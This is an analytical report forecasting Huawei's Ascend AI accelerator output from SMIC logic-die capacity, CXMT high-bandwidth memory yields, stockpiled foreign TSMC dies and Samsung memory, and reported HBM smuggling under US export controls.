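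This evidence makes large expansions in 2025 and 2026 plausible, but it can't show how much of the new capacity is advanced. ASML's older immersion scanners can print 28 nm chips or, with more passes, 7 nm ones. A factory that moves a line from N+2 to N+3 also gets fewer wafers from the same machines, because N+3 needs more passes. A capacity figure that doesn't specify the process could therefore overstate future output.

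Patel and colleagues also suspect that China diverted more than $30 billion of imported equipment to advanced factories, and they report large new cleanrooms around Huawei. Neither finding supports a reliable wafer estimate, since a finished building may wait a long time for tools.

SMIC's profits are an even less direct signal. Its gross margin fell to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025, from 22.6% a year earlier. The Chinese news site Sina blamed low 7 nm yields, while SMIC blamed depreciation on new factories. SMIC's explanation is at least as plausible, because customers usually pay a contract chipmaker by the wafer and bear the cost of bad dies.

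Revenue is no better a guide to AI chip output. SMIC had record sales of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Zhao credited strong demand for AI-related chips. But the chips he named were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, not accelerators, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*.

### Phones against AI chips

Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month. They wrote that this capacity could supply millions of dies per month, which must be a mistake, because at 32 good dies per wafer it supplies about 640,000 a month, or 7.7 million a year.

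They also argued that SMIC gave Ascends a small share because phone processors, with their higher yields, made better business sense. That argument was more convincing for the 910C than it is for the 950. A wafer of 950 dies makes about 33 finished chips after packaging losses. At the price of about $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, those chips would bring in roughly $660,000. The same wafer could hold about 370 working phone chips, which would have to sell for nearly $1,800 each to match that. Memory and other parts cost more for an Ascend, but the revenue gap is wide enough that Huawei probably has a commercial reason to favour AI chips whenever it can get memory.

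Huawei could free wafers fairly quickly by cutting its phone output. This would not leave China short of phones, because Chinese brands such as Oppo and Xiaomi can still have their processors made at TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei also gets its server processors and network switches from TSMC through shell companies. If that supply stopped, those chips would compete with Ascends for SMIC's lines.

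Cambricon also wants more wafers, as it aims to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its two best models. If their dies are as large as Huawei's and 20% of them work, making 300,000 of the better models would take about 1,600 wafers a month for each die in the package. SMIC can supply that many, although Cambricon's orders might delay Huawei's while production lines are full.

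### Eight months from wafer to chip

JP Morgan's analysts estimate that SMIC needs about six months to process a wafer of 910C dies, and that packaging and module assembly take another two. TSMC completes the whole process for similar chips in about three months, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC's extra patterning steps probably account for some of the difference.

Once a production line is running steadily, its monthly output doesn't depend on how long each wafer takes. If SMIC starts 10,000 wafers a month and each takes six months, it finishes 10,000 a month, with 60,000 in progress. The delay matters when capacity is growing, because the wafers finished each month were started when the factory was smaller. It also slows learning, since engineers may wait months to find out whether a change to an early step improved the finished dies.

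A forecast of the chips Huawei finishes in 2027 depends on the wafers SMIC starts between about May 2026 and April 2027. If capacity grows steadily between Patel and colleagues' year-end figures, it averages about 58,000 wafers a month over that period. Multiplying their year-end 2027 figure of 80,000 by twelve would overstate the year's dies by nearly 40%.

### The logic-die calculation

Erich Grunewald, who researches AI chips and export controls, has estimated how many Ascend dies SMIC could make in a year:

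> 60,000 wafers a month × 12 × 75% for Huawei × 50% of those for AI × dies per wafer × yield ≈ 10 million

The first four terms come to 270,000 wafers a year, or 22,500 a month. Reaching 10 million dies a year would take 37 good dies per wafer, or a 46% yield for 666 mm² dies. At a 40% yield, the total would be 8.7 million. His median is 9.4 million, and a median can differ a little from the product of the central inputs when the inputs have lopsided ranges.

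The formula only multiplies its inputs, so a 10% error in any one of them changes the result by 10%, and the least certain inputs matter most. The ranges below are judgements. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at Grunewald's values.

| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Dies per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month | 60,000 | 25,000–65,000 | 4.2–10.8 million |
| Huawei's share | 75% | 60–85% | 8.0–11.3 million |
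| Share of Huawei's wafers for AI | 50% | 15–70% | 3.0–14.0 million |
| Yield of a 666 mm² die | 46% | 25–55% | 5.4–11.9 million |

The share of wafer capacity used for AI chips affects the output forecast most. Huawei can change that share within a few months, while capacity and yield take years to improve. Capacity has the second-largest effect, and most of its range lies below the value Grunewald used.

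The low estimate of the AI share is based on what Huawei seems to need. Epoch AI forecasts 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which would require about 3 million logic dies, or 3.75 million if 20% of packages fail. Because some of these are the 950's small dies, making them would take only about 5,500 wafers a month at a defect density of 0.14 per cm², or about 9,700 at 0.24. Even a capacity of 20,000 advanced wafers a month would cover the higher number if Huawei's phones took 7,000 or 8,000, though with little to spare. Logic dies would limit Ascend output in 2026 only if capacity was at the bottom of the reported range, yields were poor and phones took more wafers than that. Otherwise memory would run out first, so an estimate of 10 million dies is what SMIC could make for Huawei, and it will probably make far fewer.

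## Domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory

China is a large producer of ordinary memory but has barely begun to make HBM. CXMT earned 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If memory limits Ascend output, the forecast depends on how many of CXMT's wafers go into HBM and how many of the resulting stacks work.

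### How memory makers build a stack

An HBM stack starts as ordinary-looking DRAM wafers and then goes through several extra steps:

1. The factory etches thousands of narrow holes into each wafer and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) will carry data and power between the layers.
2. It tests the dies and marks the bad ones.
3. It glues the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper.
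4. It cuts out the good dies and bonds eight or twelve of them on top of one another, over a base die that connects the stack to the processor.
5. It tests the finished stack.

Wang and colleagues list heat stress, cracked dies, warping and faulty bonds among the usual problems. In June 2026 they assumed that 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer stacks pass the first test and that 70% of the stacks then work, for an overall yield of about 25%. The testing in step 2 is essential because, if only 35% of dies are good, only about one stack in 4,400 made from untested dies would have eight good ones (0.35^8).

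A 70% stacking yield for eight-layer stacks means that each layer has about a 4.4% chance of ruining the stack. At the same rate, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work, and each failure would waste twelve good dies. Wang and colleagues call stacking CXMT's main obstacle, but by their figures CXMT loses more dies before stacking begins.

Export controls cover these steps unevenly. According to Epoch AI's list, the tools that fill the vias are controlled, but Tokyo Electron can still sell etching tools, and most thinning and bonding equipment faces few or no restrictions. Patel and colleagues add that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and can replace restricted bonding machines with older, slower ones.

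### Which work needs HBM

Text generation needs HBM because the chip must reread much of the model for every new word. The Ascend 950DT, with 144 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, can read its whole memory about 28 times a second, and the 950PR, with 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s, about 12 times. When a chip serves many users at once, they share each read of the model, but the chip must still read separate stored data for each user.

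Training also moves large amounts of data in and out of memory. Much of it now includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a lot of text and learns from the results, so memory bandwidth limits this work too. Prefill is less affected by slow memory because the chip processes many words of the prompt in parallel and does more arithmetic for each byte it reads.

### CXMT's capacity and accounts

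Wang and colleagues estimated both CXMT's total capacity and the part that goes to HBM:

| End of year | All DRAM (wafers a month) | HBM (wafers a month) | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

The total for 2026 is fairly well supported. *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) reports that the bank Nomura also gives 350,000, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* describes a Citrini Research model with the same figure. For 2030, however, Nomura expects about 600,000 and Citrini 950,000.

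The HBM column is much less certain because it depends partly on the assumption that the government will push CXMT to make more. CXMT's prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary memory brought in about 99% of the company's 2025 revenue, which leaves roughly $87 million for everything else. At $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM, that would pay for at most about 360,000 stacks of 16 GB. IFP's figure for 2025 is well below that, at 40,000 stacks.

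CXMT's accounts will be a weaker check for 2026 because memory prices have risen so much. Its first-half revenue was RMB 150.3 billion, with a gross margin of 85%, according to 腾讯科技's *全球首发，雷军点赞！长鑫官宣LPDDR6内存量产* (2026). Wang and colleagues expected more than $50 billion for the full year. Two million 24 GB stacks, at the same $15 per gigabyte, would add only about $720 million, or 1.4% of $50 billion.

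### From samples to mass production

HBM comes in generations, each faster than the last: HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and now HBM4. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip to HBM3E. On 31 August The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Three weeks later 虎嗅网's *长鑫存储宣布第五代DRAM技术平台G5量产，工艺达1c节点级别* (2026) described this as trial production that had not been officially confirmed.

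Sources told Reuters in late October that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and would begin limited production within two months. They put the yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3.

In early December, Nomura put CXMT's HBM3E yield after final testing at about 25%. Two days later, Morgan Stanley reported that CXMT had started mass production of HBM3E in November with a yield of about 40%. The bank expected the yield to reach 50–70% by the second quarter of 2027.

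Both figures could be right if Morgan Stanley was counting good dies before stacking, since a stacking yield of about 62% would then bring its 40% down to Nomura's 25%. Taiwanese, Korean and mainland Chinese news outlets have reported the 40% figure, including 장 (2026) in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* and 快科技 (2026) in *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了*, but it comes from one Morgan Stanley note, so these reports amount to one piece of evidence.

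The start date is probably more reliable than the yield, since it fits the October forecast from Reuters' sources. It is also compatible with Downing's statement in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume, because a line that started that month would have produced very little by then.

### From wafers to stacks to chips

An HBM die measures about 11 mm on each side, or 121 mm². By the same formula that gives logic dies per wafer, a 300 mm wafer holds about 523 of them. The rest of the conversion goes like this:

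1. 523 dies are enough for about 65 stacks of eight layers.
2. At an overall yield of 25%, about 16 of those stacks work.
3. A 96 GB Ascend 950DT needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight, so 16 stacks are enough for four 950DTs or two 910Cs.
4. If 70% of packages work, one memory wafer ends up in about 2.9 finished 950DTs or 1.4 finished 910Cs.

The estimate of 16 stacks per wafer could be too high. It leaves out the base dies, which take some extra silicon, and CXMT's older process may need a larger die to store the same amount of data.

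At a 58% yield, one SMIC wafer supplies the logic for about 41 Ascend 950s. Giving each of them four HBM stacks would take 164 stacks, or about ten memory wafers. At SK Hynix's 70% yield, the same stacks would take fewer than four wafers. Improving HBM yield would therefore help Huawei far more at the moment than a similar improvement in logic yield.

### Two million stacks or seven million

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. The later wafer figures can imply a much larger number. At 30,000 wafers a month for a year, 65 stacks per wafer before yield losses, and a 30% yield, CXMT would make about 7 million.

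| Stacks | 910Cs (eight stacks, 70% packaging yield) | 96 GB 950DTs (four stacks, 70% packaging yield) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 175,000 | 350,000 |
| 7 million | 610,000 | 1.2 million |

Patel and colleagues themselves gave 250,000–300,000 910Cs for 2 million stacks, with no allowance for packages that fail.

Most of the gap comes from timing. CXMT was not due to reach 30,000 wafers a month until the end of 2026. With Epoch AI's five-month lag, chips finished in 2026 use wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026. If capacity grew steadily, that comes to roughly 100,000 wafers, compared with 360,000 in the larger calculation. At a 25% yield, they would make about 1.6 million stacks, which is close to the older, lower forecast.

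Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 points to the same conclusion. Given Epoch's assumptions about packaging, Huawei's share and XMC's output, the forecast implies about 1.4 million usable stacks from CXMT.

Even this estimate now looks high. It assumes that wafers started in the first half of 2026 became working stacks, but CXMT was still struggling with HBM3 and had not reached mass production of HBM3E. Probably fewer than 100,000 of the accelerators finished in 2026 contain Chinese HBM.

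### XMC and the other entrants

XMC, a subsidiary of YMTC, is the only Chinese company other than CXMT that Epoch AI includes in its HBM estimates for the next two years. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Citrini puts the combined DRAM capacity of YMTC and XMC at about 50,000 wafers a month, but not all of that is suitable for HBM.

Citrini also reports that the government is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with XMC, Fujian Jinhua and SwaySure. Jinhua expects equipment for its first 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Citrini describes SwaySure's 140,000-wafer factory in Shenzhen as already built, although its table shows no output there before 2030. Each of these companies has to make ordinary DRAM reliably before it can stack it, so they matter little for chips finished by 2028.

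### Huawei's ways round the shortage

Huawei's main answer so far is the 950PR, which uses slower memory. CXMT can also make more of this memory per wafer. Wang and colleagues estimate that a CXMT wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. The 750,000 950PRs that Epoch AI expects for 2026 need about 96 million GB of memory, and the 240,000 950DTs need about 23 million GB of HBM. If CXMT supplied both, memory for the 950PRs would take at most 1.4 times as many wafers as HBM for the 950DTs, and Huawei would get about three times as many chips.

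A 950PR has the same H100e rating as a 950DT but only 40% of its memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues think memory this slow is unsuitable for reinforcement learning on the leading language models or for serving them to users on a large scale. Their claim seems too strong for prefill, but 750,000 950PRs would still be a poor substitute for the same number of 950DTs in training.

Huawei has also designed its own memory, and in September 2025 it announced two types for the Ascend 950, the cheaper HiBL 1.0 and the faster HiZQ 2.0. すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) describes both as HBM, whereas Epoch AI infers that the 950PR's memory isn't HBM. A count of Ascends with Huawei HBM could therefore be off by hundreds of thousands of chips. Downing noted that Huawei ships its HBM without naming the manufacturer, which could be CXMT, XMC or, through intermediaries, a foreign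 company.

The preliminary programme of ISSCC, a leading chip-design conference, lists a Huawei paper for February 2027 on the company's next design, a custom HBM with 4,096 data lines, twice the 2,048 in the HBM4 standard. Huawei's stack could therefore move twice as much data as HBM4 at the same speed per line, or match HBM4 with lines half as fast, which would suit a manufacturer whose dies are slow.

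However, Huawei builds this stack by bonding five whole wafers together before cutting them, so the factory can't pick out good dies first, and a bad die in any layer can spoil the stack. If 80% of the dies on each wafer worked, about 33% of the stacks would work (0.8^5). At the 35% yield that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's HBM dies, fewer than 1% would. Spare circuits could rescue some stacks, but the method needs much better wafers than CXMT seems to have. A conference paper usually means only that a test chip works, so the design should hardly change a forecast for 2027.

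### How fast could output grow?

One argument for a fast ramp in HBM output is that yields can improve quickly. Samsung and SK Hynix began HBM3E production in 2024 with yields of only 10–20%, according to 快科技, and are now at around 70%. If CXMT really started at 40%, it could plausibly pass 50% within a year. Converting half of its 2026 wafer capacity to HBM would also yield more than 30 million stacks a year, even if only 25% were usable. CXMT's newest DRAM process, G5, fits at least 50% more dies on a wafer than the previous one, before counting bad dies, though Wang and colleagues expect G5 to be hard to use for HBM.

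Chinese chip designers badly need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reuters' sources said HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, so CXMT may be able to charge enough to cover the cost of its poor yields.

The case for a slow ramp is mainly commercial. CXMT earns so much from ordinary memory that it has less reason to shift to HBM, and Morgan Stanley expects DRAM supply to remain about 15% short of demand in 2027, which would keep those profits high. If ordinary memory prices fell, HBM would become more attractive. The technical evidence is also mixed. CXMT's RMB 17.1 billion HBM stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year, and future Ascend chips will probably need twelve-layer stacks.

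Morgan Stanley's own forecast is cautious, even with an assumed 40% yield. It expects China's HBM3E supply in 2027 to be enough for about 800,000 accelerators, fewer than a fifth of the AI chips it expects China to ship. At a 70% packaging yield, 800,000 accelerators would need about 4.6 million stacks if each used four, or about 9 million if each used eight.

The wafer figures give a similar range. If CXMT follows the path that Wang and colleagues expect, it will start about 385,000 HBM wafers in time for chips finished in 2027, and about 725,000 for 2028. At a 25% yield, those would make 6.3 million and 12 million eight-layer stacks. The late start in 2026 is a reason to lower the 2027 estimate, and improving yield is a reason to raise the 2028 estimate, unless CXMT keeps its wafers for ordinary memory.

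A reasonable central guess is 4 million stacks for chips finished in 2027, with a 90% interval of 1 to 9 million. That would be enough for about 700,000 of Huawei's 96 GB 950DTs, but Huawei would have to share the supply with its Chinese rivals. For 2028 the guess is 12 million stacks, with an interval of 4 to 25 million. Both guesses assume eight-layer stacks. A switch to twelve layers would reduce the number of stacks by at least a third, but would not reduce the total memory by as much.

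## Stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while CXMT made enough HBM for about 5,000 Ascend 910Cs. Nearly all the memory in the Ascends therefore came from abroad, and so did many of the logic dies. Ascend shipments for 2024 and 2025 mostly reflect how fast Huawei used up foreign parts, so they greatly overstate what Chinese factories could have supplied.

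### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

The 2020 rule stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, but Huawei used Sophgo as a go-between. Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer allied with Bitmain, which sells cryptocurrency-mining machines. TechSpot, citing Reuters' sources, reports that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7 nm wafers this way. The wafers held 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

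TechInsights exposed the scheme in October 2024 when it found a TSMC die in a 910B. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, TSMC then stopped supplying Huawei's proxies and began an internal investigation. Verdict reports that Washington blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025 and that the Commerce Department investigated TSMC.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* describes only a possible fine, with no official action when it was published, though some accounts say the department fined TSMC $1 billion. The sum looks like the maximum, because the rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, which was $500 million.

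Estimates of the die bank's size are fairly consistent. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, which is consistent with 2.9 million. The Wire China, a news magazine, describes a stockpile of 2 to 3 million "AI chips", which could mean dies or finished chips. If they are dies, they would make only 1 to 1.5 million 910Cs.

Huawei's stockpile of foreign dies could have supplied nearly every Ascend chip of 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, 653,000 of them 910Cs. Those chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs. If 20–30% of packages failed, Huawei would have needed 2.5 to 3.1 million dies. Shipments in those years are therefore almost no evidence of what SMIC could make.

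SMIC made some Ascend dies. It began raising output in the third quarter of 2024, and Tom's Hardware reports SemiAnalysis's view that Huawei would have run out of dies in 2025 without that increase. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to last until about June 2026 at the latest. The exact date matters little for later forecasts, because the Ascend 950 uses a smaller die of a different design and can't use the stockpiled dies.

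Nvidia cited the stockpile in a report to the US government as one reason to let it sell more chips to China. It argued that the stock and SMIC's growing capacity would let Huawei meet demand around the world. Lennart Heim, a researcher on chips and AI policy, drew the opposite conclusion from the stockpile, telling The Wire China that Huawei would hardly have gone to TSMC if it could have made that many chips at home. Heim's reading seems better for 2024, but SMIC had improved by 2026, so the stockpile is weaker evidence of Huawei's present position.

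A second die bank is unlikely, with perhaps a 3–5% chance of another diversion of a million or more Ascend dies by the end of 2028. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour they couldn't verify that another intermediary was still supplying Huawei with TSMC wafers. *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (Taipei Times, 2026) reports that two US senators asked in June 2026 for tighter rules on contract chipmakers that make AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. Under the November 2026 rule, chipmakers can no longer rely on a customer's own description of a design's performance, and TSMC has reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, 2026). Huawei also has little use for more logic dies while memory is scarce.

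### What engineers found inside the 910C

TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses of a 910C. On 3 October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’* reports that the memory was HBM2E, an older type. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and that TSMC had since stopped producing it.

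Patel and colleagues had already written in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies.

These findings prove that Huawei used foreign parts, but they don't show what share of its chips contained them. Even if SMIC had made the dies for 45% of all Ascends, five chips picked at random would all contain TSMC dies about one time in twenty (0.55^5). The actual samples weren't random. Huawei probably used its oldest dies first, so early chips would contain more TSMC silicon than later ones.

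### Thirteen million memory stacks

Chinese companies began stockpiling HBM well before the December 2024 controls. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* reported in August 2024 that buyers ranged from satellite manufacturers to Tencent. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* cites CSIS as saying that Huawei learned of the planned controls that month and bought HBM mostly from Samsung until they were imposed.

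Of the 13 million HBM stacks that Patel and colleagues count, Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million shipped in December 2024. They explain that Samsung had memory to sell because it had failed to win HBM orders from Western chip designers. Since a stack takes months to make, Samsung must already have had most of those 7 million in stock or in production.

Epoch AI estimates how much of this was left for 2026:

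1. Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei used up 7.6 million stacks to make them.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

Epoch AI then assumes that some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, leaving enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. That brings the total for 2026 to 430,000.

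The answer is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in the inputs change it a lot. The table below varies one input at a time and excludes the smuggled memory.

| Assumption | 910Cs left for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's inputs | 280,000 |
| Huawei got 70% of the stacks | 150,000 |
| Huawei got 90% of the stacks | 410,000 |
| 70% of packages work | 150,000 |
| 90% of packages work | 410,000 |
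| Subtract every Ascend shipped in 2024 and 2025, on SemiAnalysis's figures | About 60,000 |

The last row may explain why estimates of when China's foreign HBM would run out differ. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by the end of that year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile would last into 2026. Epoch AI subtracts only the memory used in chips made from late 2024 onwards. If the 13 million stacks included memory that Huawei had already put into chips earlier in 2024, very little would have been left by 2026. In February 2026, AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* still described stockpiled Korean memory as Huawei's main source, which slightly favours the later date.

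Epoch AI points out that the old 16 GB stacks don't suit the 950DT, so Huawei would probably use any leftovers to make more 910Cs. If new 910Cs are still appearing in late 2027, that would be evidence that the stockpile was larger than these estimates.

By Epoch AI's figures, 510,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 use foreign HBM. These make up about a third of the chips but 44% of the computing power, because the 910C, which uses foreign HBM, is rated faster than the 950.

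### The evidence on smuggling

Smuggling continued after the controls, though nobody has a good estimate of how much memory it brings in. The December 2024 rule restricts HBM sold alone, but its limits on HBM packaged with a processor depend mainly on the processor. Reporters say smugglers exploit this gap by attaching the memory to a weak processor, exporting the package legally or under a false pretext, and recovering the memory in China.

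In April 2025, Patel and colleagues publicly alleged that CoAsia, Samsung's HBM distributor for Greater China, was supplying memory to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design firm, and that Chinese buyers could remove it from Faraday's packages. CoAsia's revenue had jumped just after the controls began. Faraday denied breaking the rules or having ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this flow had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal.

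Epoch AI uses the same revenue figures to estimate volume. It counts CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue above a baseline as sales of smuggled memory, converts that revenue to gigabytes at $15 each, and assumes Huawei received 80% of the total. The 150,000 chips' worth of memory for 2025 implies about $450 million of excess revenue, and the 80,000 950DTs for 2026 imply about $200 million.

The estimate could be too high or too low. If the distributors charged $30 per gigabyte, the volume would be half as large. Revenue could also rise for reasons other than smuggling, especially in 2026, when memory prices rose sharply. But the method misses any smuggler who doesn't buy through these two companies. Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and treats it as a scenario.

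The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, published in November 2026, draws on interviews with smugglers, Huawei's customers and others who know Huawei's supply chain. According to the summary in Stan (2026), *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*, Huawei told some customers that the Ascend 960DT would largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies said they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

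The Information said the extent of the smuggling was unclear. TechRadar noted that the report relied on anonymous dealers and gave no data on shipment volumes, seizures or failure rates. Still, the report weakens the view AI Frontiers expressed in February 2026 that the gap was apparently contained.

Huawei's request to customers is probably the most useful part of the report because it suggests that Huawei expects to be short of suitable memory in 2027, even though CXMT is now making HBM3E. Huawei may instead want customers to bear the cost and legal risk of buying smuggled parts, but it would have less reason to ask if Chinese memory were plentiful.

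These sources shouldn't be added together, because the same parts may appear in more than one. Epoch AI warns in its work on smuggled Nvidia chips, a separate trade, that investigators may see the same chips once when they leave the legal supply chain and again when dealers resell them. Likewise, a stack counted in CoAsia's revenue could turn up again with a broker in Shenzhen.

### What a $4,000 price shows

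A Shenzhen broker told The Information that one HBM3E unit, which TechRadar takes to mean a stack, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At Epoch AI's $15 per gigabyte, a 24 GB stack would cost $360 and a 36 GB stack $540. The earlier price was therefore close to normal, which suggests that HBM was not very scarce in China in late 2025.

The increase may mean that the controls are working. If smugglers could easily bring in millions of stacks, competition among them would lower the price. At $4,000 a stack, the four stacks in a 96 GB 950DT would cost $16,000, most of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed for the whole chip. The 288 GB in a 960DT would cost $32,000 to $48,000, depending on the size of the stacks. Few customers can pay that much for hundreds of thousands of chips.

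The high price may instead attract more smugglers. A profit of more than $3,000 on a part that fits in a pocket would make up for many broken stacks and considerable risk. Demand has also grown, because the new Ascends need faster memory than the old stockpile can provide. If demand quadrupled over the year, the price could have risen even if smuggling doubled.

We can therefore infer from the price that HBM3E is scarce in China, but not how much is arriving. The price also comes from a single broker, and part of the rise reflects a worldwide memory shortage. It is reasonable to be more confident that memory will limit Ascend output in 2027, and to raise the upper estimate for smuggling while leaving the central estimate about the same.

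### Separating a stock from a flow

Each stockpiled part can go into only one chip, so a forecast should subtract parts from the stockpile as Huawei uses them and count no more chips from it once it runs out. Of the 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, 430,000 depend on the old stockpile or the smuggled memory that stretched it. A forecast for 2027 therefore should not simply extend the growth from 800,000 Ascends in 2025, which would give about 2.8 million. The central forecast for 2027 should include no chips from the stockpile, though there is a small chance that it yields up to 100,000 more 910Cs.

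Smuggling can continue from year to year, though enforcement could reduce it at any time. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate for 2026 is equivalent to about 500,000 stacks of 24 GB for all Chinese buyers. Without good evidence of a trend, 500,000 is also a fair central guess for 2027 and for 2028, with a 90% interval of 50,000 to 2 million a year. The central guess would add about 13% to the 4 million Chinese stacks guessed for 2027, but only about 4% to the 12 million guessed for 2028.

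The forecast should treat smuggling as dependent on Chinese production. If CXMT's yields disappoint, memory prices will stay high and smugglers will have more reason to take risks, whereas if CXMT does well, prices and smuggling should both fall. Smuggling therefore makes up for part of any shortfall in Chinese production, which slightly narrows the forecast range for total memory.

A change in policy deserves a separate scenario. Patel and colleagues report that during trade talks in 2025, China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines. If the United States agreed, legal imports could quickly exceed smuggled ones, although Korean memory makers have far less to spare now than in 2024. A tighter rule announced well before it took effect could also add to supply for a while, since Chinese buyers would probably rush to build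 a new stockpile.

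## Models of total chip output

Published forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output range from about 150,000 to 1.3 million H100e. Much of that spread comes from what forecasters count. The lowest figures include only chips that can be made with the available Chinese HBM. The higher ones add chips with slower, stockpiled or smuggled memory, or start from Huawei's own plans.

### Counting only Chinese HBM

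In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast how many chips the supplies of logic dies and memory would each allow, and took the smaller number. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory. But they assumed that no foreign HBM would be left and that there would be no smuggling, so CXMT's 2 million HBM stacks limited the total to 250,000–300,000 910Cs, or 200,000–240,000 H100e. That is about a third of the number of chips they forecast for 2025. They gave no uncertainty interval.

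The forecast of total output was too low mainly because Huawei found other memory. Patel and colleagues left out chips with slower memory, such as Huawei's later 950PR.

Erich Grunewald, who estimated that SMIC could make about 9.4 million Ascend dies a year, also simulated how many chips China could finish. His simulation repeatedly drew a value for each uncertain input from its range and calculated the total. His median for 2026 is 40,000 B300e, or about 150,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 25,000 to 200,000 B300e. The median equals about 190,000 910Cs, which would use only 4% of the dies SMIC could make. The share is so small because he too expected HBM to run out first.

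The interval extends 15,000 below the median and 160,000 above it. Grunewald also expected domestically produced Ascends to make up about a quarter of the 320,000 B300e that China would acquire in 2026, or 80,000. The median and the 80,000 are compatible if the quarter is an average, since a few very high outcomes raise an average much more than a median. The 80,000 figure is probably the better one to use when adding his forecast to others.

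### Starting from Huawei's plans

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies across all its products, according to a repost on SemiWiki. The projections included dies Huawei already had in stock, according to the blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society, so the plan was not a forecast of what SMIC would make that year. Making the 910Cs alone would require 4.8 million HBM stacks, more than twice what Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT.

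In October 2025, IFP converted both forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output to B300e, which gave 62,000 for SemiAnalysis's forecast and 160,000 for Bloomberg's. At IFP's rate of about 0.2 B300e per 910C, Bloomberg's figure is equivalent to 800,000 910Cs, the number that 1.6 million dies would make if there were enough memory for all of them. The range is the gap between two forecasts, not a 90% interval, and actual output could easily fall outside it.

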